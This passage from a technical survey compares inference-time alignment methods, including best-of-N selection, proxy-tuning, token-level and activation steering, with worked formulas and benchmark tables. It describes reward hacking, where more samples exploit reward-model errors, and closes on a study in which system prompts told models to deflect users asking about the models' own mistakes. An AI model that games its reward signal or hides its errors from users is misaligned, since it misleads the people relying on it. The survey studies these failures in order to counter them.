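where $\pi_N$ is the distribution of delivered answers. The limit is 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) for $N = 4$, about 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.91 for $N = 1{,}000$. A small divergence is desirable because it suggests that the composed system keeps most of the upstream model's abilities.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, paired with a reward model that scores 1 higher. However large $N$ is, selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, which is a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when $N$ samples are unlikely to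 contain the same answer twice, which is usually true of essays but not of yes-or-no questions.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-$N$ beats a single sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time when the reward model is the judge. This is because a fresh answer added to the original $N$ has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being the best. For $N = 16$, the limit is 94%, or a net win rate of 88 points. People who disagree with the reward model may see a much smaller improvement.

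### Answers the upstream model rarely writes

A selector can only return what the upstream model has written. If a good answer has probability $p$ per sample, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being a good answer, even a perfect selector needs 693 samples for a 50% chance of finding one. A corrector or a better prompt is a better choice for such requests, because either can produce answers that the upstream model would hardly ever give to the original request.

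An average refusal rate doesn't show whether sampling several answers will help. Suppose an upstream model refuses harmless medical questions 30% of the time. If each question has a 30% chance of refusal every time it is sent, four samples will all be refusals in fewer than 1% of cases, and a good selector can almost eliminate the problem. But if the model always refuses the same 30% of questions, sampling changes nothing. A developer can find out which case applies by sending the same few dozen questions ten times each.

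### When more samples make answers worse

The formula for finding rare good answers applies equally to rare bad ones. Suppose an upstream model gives a good answer 20% of the time, a mediocre one 79% of the time, and otherwise a bad one that the reward model mistakenly scores above everything else. An example would be a confident answer full of invented references. Best-of-$N$ then delivers a good answer only if the samples include a good one and no overrated one:

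| Samples | Good answer delivered | Overrated bad answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 83% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Quality peaks at 14 samples and then falls sharply, although the reward model's average score keeps rising. This is called reward over-optimization, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a fall in true quality beyond some setting while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep increasing. The reward model in the example does well on ordinary tests because it misjudges only one answer in a hundred.

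In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) observed the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems, using OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They also worked out how much of the decline a better selection rule can prevent.

### Coverage and hedged selection

Huang and colleagues assume that every answer has a true quality $r^*(x,y)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, which the selector can't see. The selector has only the reward model's estimate $\hat r(x,y)$, whose average squared error on the upstream model's own answers is $\varepsilon^2$. They compare the selector with an ideal model $\pi^*$ and measure how well the upstream model covers the ideal model's answers:

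$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the ideal model always gives one particular answer, and the upstream model gives it with probability 0.1%, then $C$ is 1,000.

For $N$ sufficiently large relative to $C$, the average quality that best-of-$N$ loses compared with the ideal model is, up to a constant factor, at most

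$$R_{\max}\, \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}.$$

As the number of samples grows, the left term shrinks because a good answer is easier to find, but the right term grows because the samples include more of the rare answers on which the reward model is badly wrong. Even with the best number of samples, the loss scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which scales with $\varepsilon$. Leaving out the other factors, an error of 0.01 gives 0.046 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. Best-of-$N$ nearly reaches the lower figure only if the upstream model covers every answer of the ideal model well, not just the average one, which is a much stricter condition.

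Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, hedges against errors in the reward model. It aims to deliver each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \cdot \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$, and the method sets the cutoff $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below the cutoff drop out, and the rest enter a lottery in which higher scores get better odds. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, for example, the cutoff is one third. The best answer then wins 58% of the time, the next 33% and the third 8%. With a $\beta$ of 0.05 the best answer always wins, as in best-of-$N$.

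The hedge works because no answer can become more than about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely, however many samples the developer draws. With a well-chosen $\beta$ and enough samples, the loss is at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the theoretical limit. Further samples don't weaken this guarantee. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the developer won't know, so the developer has to find it by testing. The framework also lets a selector see each answer's probability, but this algorithm doesn't use it, so it works through a text-only API.

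The experiments give less reason to switch. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K with four reward models.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Hedging prevented the damage from the weakest reward model, but replacing that model helped far more. The setup of the comparison also favored hedging, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for their own method and a fixed, very large $N$ for best-of-$N$. Even so, many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because answers to their tasks were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-$N$ is already close to optimal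 in that case.

Block later questioned the theory's choice of measures in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Most reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of their scores has little meaning. Doubling every score, for example, changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-$N$ picks. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often the reward model picks the wrong winner between two ordinary samples, and judge the selector by its win rate instead of its average quality. By these measures, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal. A large $N$ can still lead to reward hacking, so they propose a different hedge, which penalizes making answers more than a set number of times as likely as before. They prove that its win rate doesn't decay as $N$ grows, and that the earlier hedge can do arbitrarily worse by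 this measure.

The two results are compatible. Win rate is a reasonable target for tone or readability, but it doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is, so average quality is a better target when a few answers could do serious harm.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* covers another hedge, soft best-of-$n$, which picks a candidate at random but favors higher scores, with a setting that can make all candidates equally likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism to limit reward hacking in best-of-$N$. Before adopting any hedge, a developer can try several values of $N$ and have people, or a judge other than the reward model, check the delivered answers. If quality is still rising at the largest $N$ the budget allows, hedging offers little benefit.

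### Choosing chunk by chunk

Best-of-$N$ generates every answer in full, even when the first sentence has already gone wrong. Search methods score partial answers and continue only the promising ones. Pan and colleagues describe several, including TreeBoN, which combines best-of-$N$ with a tree of partial answers, and RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own text and rewinds when necessary.

An ordinary reward model is a poor guide here because it learned to score complete answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use two small language models instead, one with preference training and one without. The score of a partial answer $y'$ is

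$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y' \mid x).$$

A passage scores well if preference training made the small model more likely to write it. This score is the same as DPO's reward, apart from a constant factor and a term that depends only on the request. It is a sum over tokens, so it can be computed at any point in the text.

The search keeps $W$ partial answers at a time. For each one, the upstream model writes $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens, and the small models score all $W \times K$ results. The best $W$ are kept for the next round, and when all of them are complete, the highest-scoring one goes to the user. With $W = 1$ and unlimited $L$, this is best-of-$K$. The small models convert the text to their own tokens before scoring it, so the upstream model can use a different vocabulary. Methods that combine the models' token probabilities directly usually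 require a shared vocabulary.

The best number of partial answers to keep depends on the task. With a total of 16 continuations per round, Zhou and colleagues got the most positive film reviews by keeping one partial answer, and the best summaries by keeping eight and sampling two continuations of each. They suggest that summaries benefit from several candidates because an early choice can lead to a dead end.

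On AlpacaEval 2.0, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%, so a weak model can apparently help a stronger one by selecting better text than it can write. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, accessed through its API, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The search used long chunks of 100 tokens for that model because the API had to reprocess the request and the partial answer in each round.

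GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues any text it receives, including a partial answer. Current flagship APIs that reject prefilled answers don't allow this, so chunk-level search, like Stream Aligner, is mainly an option for open-weight models.

### A small scorer trained for the task

General reward models may know little about a particular task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, train a scorer for each task, starting from a language model with only 100 or 300 million parameters. In each training example, the scorer $g$ sees one good answer $y^+$ and several worse ones, and training minimizes

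$$-\log \frac{e^{g(x, y^+)}}{\sum_k e^{g(x, y_k)}},$$

where the sum includes the good answer. With only one worse answer, this is the usual loss for a reward model. An extra penalty keeps the scores from growing too large.

The bad examples come from the composed system. After each round of training, the system answers the training questions again, and its new mistakes become the next round's bad examples. This keeps the scorer from learning only to reject errors the system no longer makes. The good examples come from the dataset's solutions, from GPT-4's choice among the samples, or from both. At run time, the system builds its answer sentence by sentence, normally keeping the three highest-scoring partial answers.

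Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler version, in which the upstream model writes complete answers and the scorer picks one. The table compares both versions with Microsoft's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps.

| System | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Cost per 1,000 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 66.6% | 67.5% | $1.22 |
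| Scorer picks a complete answer | 69.9% | 71.1% | $3.10 |
| Scorer picks sentence by sentence | 71.6% | 74.3% | $12.46 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.9% | 69.9% | $28.30 |

Picking complete answers achieved more than half of the full version's improvement on both tasks at a fraction of the cost, and it still works with current APIs, unlike the full version. Training the full version's scorer for GSM8K cost about $12, compared with $217 for fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fine-tuning raised the score from 77% to 95%, while the scorer reached 83.6% at best.

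Training a scorer on GPT-4's choices worked nearly as well as training it on the correct solutions alone (73.5% versus 73.9% accuracy on GSM8K), so a developer without an answer key could still train one.

Sun and colleagues then attached the scorers trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo to two other models without retraining. On StrategyQA, the older davinci-002 gained 15.4 points and the open-weight Mixtral-8×7B gained 4.1, but on GSM8K both gained less than 0.2 points. Davinci-002 solved only 24% of the GSM8K problems, so it had plenty of room to improve. The GSM8K scorer probably learned to recognize GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical mistakes more than correct arithmetic in general.

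### Turning scores into written feedback

A score doesn't tell the upstream model what to change. Test-time preference optimization (TPO), from Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, has the upstream model work out an explanation and use it for another attempt:

1. The upstream model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The upstream model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and explains what makes one better.
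3. It turns this explanation into suggestions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers based on the suggestions, and the reward model scores these too.

The system repeats steps 2 to 4 once, using the best and worst of all the answers so far, and returns the highest-scoring of the 15 answers. The whole process works through text, but a developer using a closed model still needs a separate reward model.

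In one example, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. The explanation describes listing five universities as a strength of one answer and mentioning only MIT as a weakness of another. The suggestions are then to add more about programs, student life and job placement. Following them can produce answers that the original request alone would almost never have produced, so TPO is less limited by coverage than best-of-$N$. However, the explanation is the upstream model's guess about what the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the suggestions are likely to include making the answer longer.

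The main results are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and for Meta's Instruct version. The DPO model in the table was trained using the same reward model that TPO used.

| System | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 27.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with TPO | 33.0% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
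| Fine-tuned Llama with DPO training | 32.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama Instruct | 36.9% | 34.9% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama Instruct with TPO | 39.1% | 48.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |

TPO raised the fine-tuned model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval by almost 24 points, but its length-corrected win rate by only 5. Longer answers therefore explain much of the raw gain, and possibly some of the gain on Arena-Hard. The improvement in mathematics is more convincing because those answers are either right or wrong. Li and colleagues also report better results on two sets of safety and preference questions, but the reward model that guided TPO also scored those answers, so the results mainly show that TPO raises the score it optimizes.

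In comparisons judged by GPT-4, TPO with its 15 answers beat best-of-30 65.2% of the time and best-of-60 57.5% of the time. Length may have influenced these judgments too, but feedback seems to make better use of a fixed number of samples. Feedback also requires a capable upstream model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward scores fell from one round to the next, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

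The TPO paper describes the method as using very little computation, because one request takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP here is a million billion operations), while training the DPO model took about 72,840. But TPO repeats its computation on every request, so after roughly 8,000 requests it has used more than the one-time training it replaced. A busy product could reach that number in minutes.

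### Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together

Developers usually look for the prompt that gives the best single answer and decide later how many answers to sample. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026) shows how this can lead them to choose the wrong prompt. Its example uses majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the samples. One prompt succeeds 40% of the time on one question and 90% on another, for an average of 65%. A second prompt succeeds 62% of the time on both. The first prompt is better for a single sample, but with ten samples its average success rate falls to about 63%, because voting lowers its success rate on the question it usually gets wrong, while the second prompt's average rises to about 77%.

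Best-of-$N$ can reverse the ranking for a different reason. Extra samples help most on questions where a prompt often fails, so they add little to a 90% success rate. With a perfect selector and two samples, the uneven prompt succeeds on 64% and 99% of tries, which averages 81.5%, while the even prompt reaches 85.6%. When answers are scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong, a prompt with a slightly lower average score but more varied answers may also be better for best-of-$N$, because only the highest score counts.

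IAPO treats each combination of a prompt and a number of samples as one option. The developer sets weights for aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and for the cost of generating text. Training tests the options in rounds and, after each round, drops the worse half for each set of weights. It saves computation by reusing samples. For example, 32 answers to a question also provide eight separate trials of best-of-4, and can be scored again under different weights.

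The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a black-box model, with 20 to 48 prompts per task and up to 32 samples. Two of the six tasks were synthetic. Of the other four, mathematics and common-sense questions used majority voting, while helpful-harmless conversations and summaries used best-of-$N$. Optimizing the prompt and the number of samples together beat choosing the prompt first and the number of samples afterwards by up to 25%, measured as reward after costs. It beat optimizing the prompt alone by up to 50%, but that comparison includes the benefit of using more than one sample. Choosing the prompt first worked about as well on the common-sense questions but clearly worse on summaries. On all the tasks, the benefit of further samples fell sharply beyond 16.

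For the best-of-$N$ tasks, reward models scored the answers in both training and testing. If a prompt and a large $N$ together exploit a flaw in the reward model, IAPO will count the result as an improvement. A developer who uses IAPO should test the chosen combination on real requests against a few combinations that cost less to run, using a different judge.

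## Adjusting token probabilities and internal activations

Unlike a selector, a module with access to the upstream model's token probabilities can change which answers the model is likely to write. A module with access to the model's internal activations can act before the model computes those probabilities. Nearly all the recent results for both approaches come from open-weight models.

### Borrowing the effect of training

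Preference training changes the probability that a model gives to each token. Proxy-tuning, introduced by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, measures that change in a small model and applies it to a large one. It uses three models: the upstream model $M$, a small pretrained-only model $M^-$, and $M^+$, the same small model after tuning. At each step, all three read the text so far and give every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score $s$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The next token then comes from

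$$\text{softmax}\left[\,s_M + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\right]$$

Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens and the question of whether people use only a tenth of their brains.

| | Yes | No | Perhaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model's logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Small tuned model's logits | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Small untuned model's logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined logits | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Probability before | 67% | 24% | 9% |
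| Probability after | 17% | 77% | 6% |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for "Yes" by 1 and raised its logit for "No" by 1.5. Adding the same shifts to the upstream model's logits changes its answer from the popular myth to the correct one. Log-probabilities can replace logits in this calculation because the two differ by the same constant for every token, and the softmax cancels that constant.

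The formula comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling attributes of text such as toxicity. Inference-time Policy Adapters (2023) also steered a model's output during generation, but Liu and colleagues point out that this method requires the user to train extra parameters. Proxy-tuning can use small models that someone else has already tuned and published.

The main test applied the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat and pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 to the pretrained-only 70-billion-parameter version.

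| Test | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat version | 7B chat version alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, elementary math | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

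Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and its chat version. That average includes one test on which proxy-tuning beat the chat version. In mathematics, it closed only about half of the gap. A developer could also run the small chat model on its own. Compared with that option (last column), proxy-tuning the large model gained 5.5 points on AlpacaFarm and 9 on GSM8K.

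Adding the large model doesn't always improve on the small tuned model. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter coding model as the tuned one, the proxy-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama solved 65.7% of the problems in a Python test, while the coding model alone solved 68.9%. The formula can also be read as adding the difference between a large and a small untuned model to the small tuned model. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference, which reflects general pretraining at a larger scale, doesn't help a model that has already specialized.

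Proxy-tuning seems to change reasoning and style more than knowledge. In the math answers, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.06 on the right, where only one result is correct. In TruthfulQA, the tokens it affected most included those that begin phrases such as "There is no scientific".

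A developer can adjust the strength by multiplying the difference between the small models by a number $\alpha$. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as $\alpha$ rose to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4. A likely reason is that stronger tuning makes the model decline more questions.

DeRa applies the same arithmetic to two versions of one model, before and after preference training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, give its formula as

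$$\text{softmax}\left[\lambda s_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)s_{\text{reference}}\right]$$

In DeRa, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the aligned model, and a higher value exaggerates the effect of its training. In tests on AlpacaEval 2, a $\lambda$ of 2 raised the length-corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 20.2% to 28.6%, but two smaller models both fell to 4.5%, from 11.4% and 8.4%. These two results are doubtful because the models' raw win rates with DeRa are also identical, which suggests a copying error. DeRa roughly doubles decoding time and memory. Zhu and colleagues propose training an extra copy of the model's bottom layer instead, which requires access to the model's weights.

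### Five log-probabilities from GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on a closed model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so they could adjust only the first token of a reply. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, which can be answered with one letter.

The 3,531 questions came from RealtimeQA, a collection based on news published after GPT-3.5's training data ended. To build the tuned model, Liu and colleagues retrieved ten articles for each question and continued training Llama-2-7B on them. They then used the change in Llama's scores for A, B, C and D to adjust GPT-3.5's scores for the same letters.

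Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about the news from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically significant, and it came from a tuned model that scored only 37.2% on its own. But that model was trained on articles retrieved for the test questions, which a real product couldn't do for questions it hasn't seen. Because the test measured knowledge of the news, it also provides little evidence that proxy-tuning could make GPT-3.5's full answers more helpful or less harmful.

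### What proxy-tuning needs from the upstream model

The three models can come from different families, but they normally need the same vocabulary because the formula adds their scores token by token. The GPT-3.5 test avoided this requirement by using only four letters as possible answers, but a full written answer would draw on the whole vocabulary.

The module also has to intervene at every token. Through an API, a 300-token answer would take 300 requests, each with the partial answer attached. On a developer's own hardware, adding two 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter one increases the computation by roughly a fifth, but adding them to a 13-billion-parameter model more than doubles it.

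With only a few log-probabilities, the module can reorder the listed tokens but can't add others. This matters because proxy-tuning sometimes works by promoting very unlikely tokens. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned the small model on math solutions that mark the final answer with four hash symbols. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned large models' answers then used this format, although those models had never been trained on it. A list of five tokens would probably have left out the hash symbols.

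If an API returns no log-probabilities, a developer could in theory estimate them by sampling the next token many times. A hundred samples per token would estimate a 10% probability with a standard error of 3 percentage points, but a 300-token answer would take 30,000 requests. Each request would also have to continue a partial answer, which several current flagship APIs don't allow. Liu and colleagues urged companies to share output probabilities so customers could use methods like theirs, but the flagship APIs have since restricted access to them.

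*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better solution to the vocabulary problem, at least for open-weight models. Its method, ByteSampler, converts a model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the small units in which computers store text. After the letters "hypot", for example, it finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover those letters, groups the sequences by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Two models with different vocabularies then give probabilities for the same set of bytes. The method works with byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a vocabulary.

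Hayase and colleagues used byte-by-byte generation to apply the difference between tuned and untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to a pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small tuned model alone. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 0.9% to 33.5%, which only matched the small tuned model. Generating one byte at a time is slower than generating one token at a time, since an English token covers about four and a half characters on average.

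The same work describes a problem for any module that edits a partial answer. If the text given to OLMo2-1B ends at "Hello wor", the model assigns the letters "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%. Its training data always encoded " world" as a single token, so it was never trained on the word split at that point. A module that returns text to a model should therefore end the text at a token boundary or use a correction such as ByteSampler.

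### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Proxy-tuning changes the probabilities at every token, including those where the upstream model has only one sensible way to continue. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, intervene only where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When it exceeds a threshold, a second model, called a value model, scores each of the ten likeliest tokens by how good the answer looks with that token added. The new probabilities are proportional to

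$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\beta V(x,\, y_{\leq t})}$$

$V$ is the value model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the steering. At the default $\beta$ of 1, if one token scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about seven. Below the threshold, the upstream model continues unchanged.

The value model has to judge unfinished answers. Earlier methods trained it to predict the whole answer's reward at every token, which led to nearly constant predictions after the first few words. Hu and colleagues require only the average of its predictions to match the reward:

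$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(x, y_{\leq t}) - R(x,y)\right)^2$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $R$ is its reward. The individual predictions can still vary, so Hu and colleagues tested whether the variation was meaningful by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through ordinary answers. In one test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the predictions for those words fell 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the answer, compared with 1.3 under the older training method. The older method was better at detecting the phrase when it came first.

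Hu and colleagues also compared entropy with random choice, a token's position in the answer, and patterns in the model's attention as ways of deciding when to steer. Entropy worked best overall. Position did fairly well on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens came mostly near the start of the answer, but worse on ordinary ones. With entropy, most models did best when the module steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and aims.

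The main evaluation used a reward model from the same series as the one that had supplied the training scores, so the two probably shared some preferences. Hu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o grade answers on a scale of one to ten, using 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval. The upstream models had only been pretrained.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Maker's instruct version |
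|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Steering only the uncertain tokens usually worked about as well as steering all of them, and it was clearly better only for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. With steering, the Qwen models matched or beat their maker's instruction-tuned versions, but the Llama models fell well short of theirs. The pretrained-only Llama models often repeated themselves or echoed the question, and choosing among ten likely tokens can't do much to fix that.

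The stronger argument for sparse steering is that it reduces computation. Scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten times the computation of ordinary decoding when the value model is as large as the upstream model. Hu and colleagues found that steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Adding sparse steering to best-of-$N$ also achieved the same quality with fewer samples. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the time from 85 seconds to 9, while memory use slightly more than doubled.

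Uncertainty is still an imperfect sign that the model needs correction. In the three-token example, the upstream model gave the myth a probability of 67%, and the entropy of its distribution was 0.83. With a threshold of 1.0, the module would not have corrected the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens with low entropy can have large effects on the rest of an answer. This kind of gate is therefore poorly suited to a model that states falsehoods confidently.

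### When the guidance is wrong

The guiding model can also be wrong. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studies this problem in Nudging, a 2025 method in which a small aligned model guides a larger model that has only been pretrained. When the larger model's most likely token has a probability below 0.4, Nudging uses the small model's most likely token instead.

Across nine models and six benchmarks, the results ranged from large gains to clear losses. On three benchmarks, pairs in which the small model intervened more often performed significantly worse, and intervention on more than about 20% of tokens generally indicated poor performance. Gan and colleagues suggest that both models do poorly at the same difficult points, and that a wrong token there makes the following text harder to continue, which triggers more interventions. Limiting interventions to 15% of tokens reduced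 performance further. On GSM8K, for example, it lowered one pair's accuracy from 67% to 58%.

Their alternative, BlendIn, mixes the two distributions instead of replacing one model's choice with the other's:

$$P_{\text{blend}} = \alpha P_g + (1-\alpha)P_b, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_b + \hat p_g} + 0.1\,P_b(t_g)$$

$P_g$ and $P_b$ are the distributions of the guidance model and the larger base model. $\hat p_g$ and $\hat p_b$ are the probabilities of their most likely tokens, and $t_g$ is the guidance model's most likely token. The small extra term gives the guidance more weight when $t_g$ is also plausible under the base model. The method limits $\alpha$ to at most 1 and picks the token with the highest blended probability.

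Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 38%, 34% and 28%, while the guidance model gives them 15%, 42% and 43%. Nudging would choose C. BlendIn sets $\alpha$ to 0.56, which gives blended probabilities of 25%, 38% and 36%, so it chooses B. B had the second-highest probability in both models, within four percentage points of the highest.

However, $\alpha$ measures the guidance model's confidence, not its reliability, so BlendIn can overrule the guidance model when its confidence is low but not when it is high. For example, if the guidance model gives a wrong token 90% probability and the base model gives its best token 30%, $\alpha$ is at least 0.75 and the wrong token gets at least 67% of the blended probability.

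Gan and colleagues report improvements over Nudging of "up to 50%". That figure comes from 100 prompts in XSTest, a safety benchmark, where the score of a Gemma model guided by a small Llama model rose from 0.10 to 0.15. On full test sets, BlendIn did little better than Nudging:

| Guidance model and base model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B guiding Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
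| Llama-3.2-1B guiding Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B guiding Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.48 |

All these gains are well within the margins of error. There is also reason to doubt the tests themselves. The pair behind the 50% figure scored 0.10 with Nudging on the sample of XSTest and 0.90 on the full set, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In a separate test of BlendIn's settings on full test sets, the first pair scored only 0.12 on GSM8K with the default settings, compared with 0.29 in the table.

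The finding about intervention rates is probably more useful than BlendIn itself. A developer can count interventions on about a hundred requests, without knowing the correct answers, and look for a different guidance model if the rate is high.

### Steering the activations

Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) used this method to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B more honest when their system prompts instructed them to deceive.

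They began with 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answered under both. At a given layer, Herbster and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones:

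$$\Pr(\text{honest} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Scaling the classifier's weights $w$ to length one gives the honesty direction $\hat v$. A token's hidden state $h$ has position $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ along this direction, and the classifier's boundary lies at $m = -b/\lVert w \rVert$. The classifier classifies tokens below the boundary as dishonest.

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using the direction:

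- Fixed steering adds the same amount of the honesty direction to every token.
- Target steering moves only the tokens below the boundary, and moves them all to one chosen position on the honest side.
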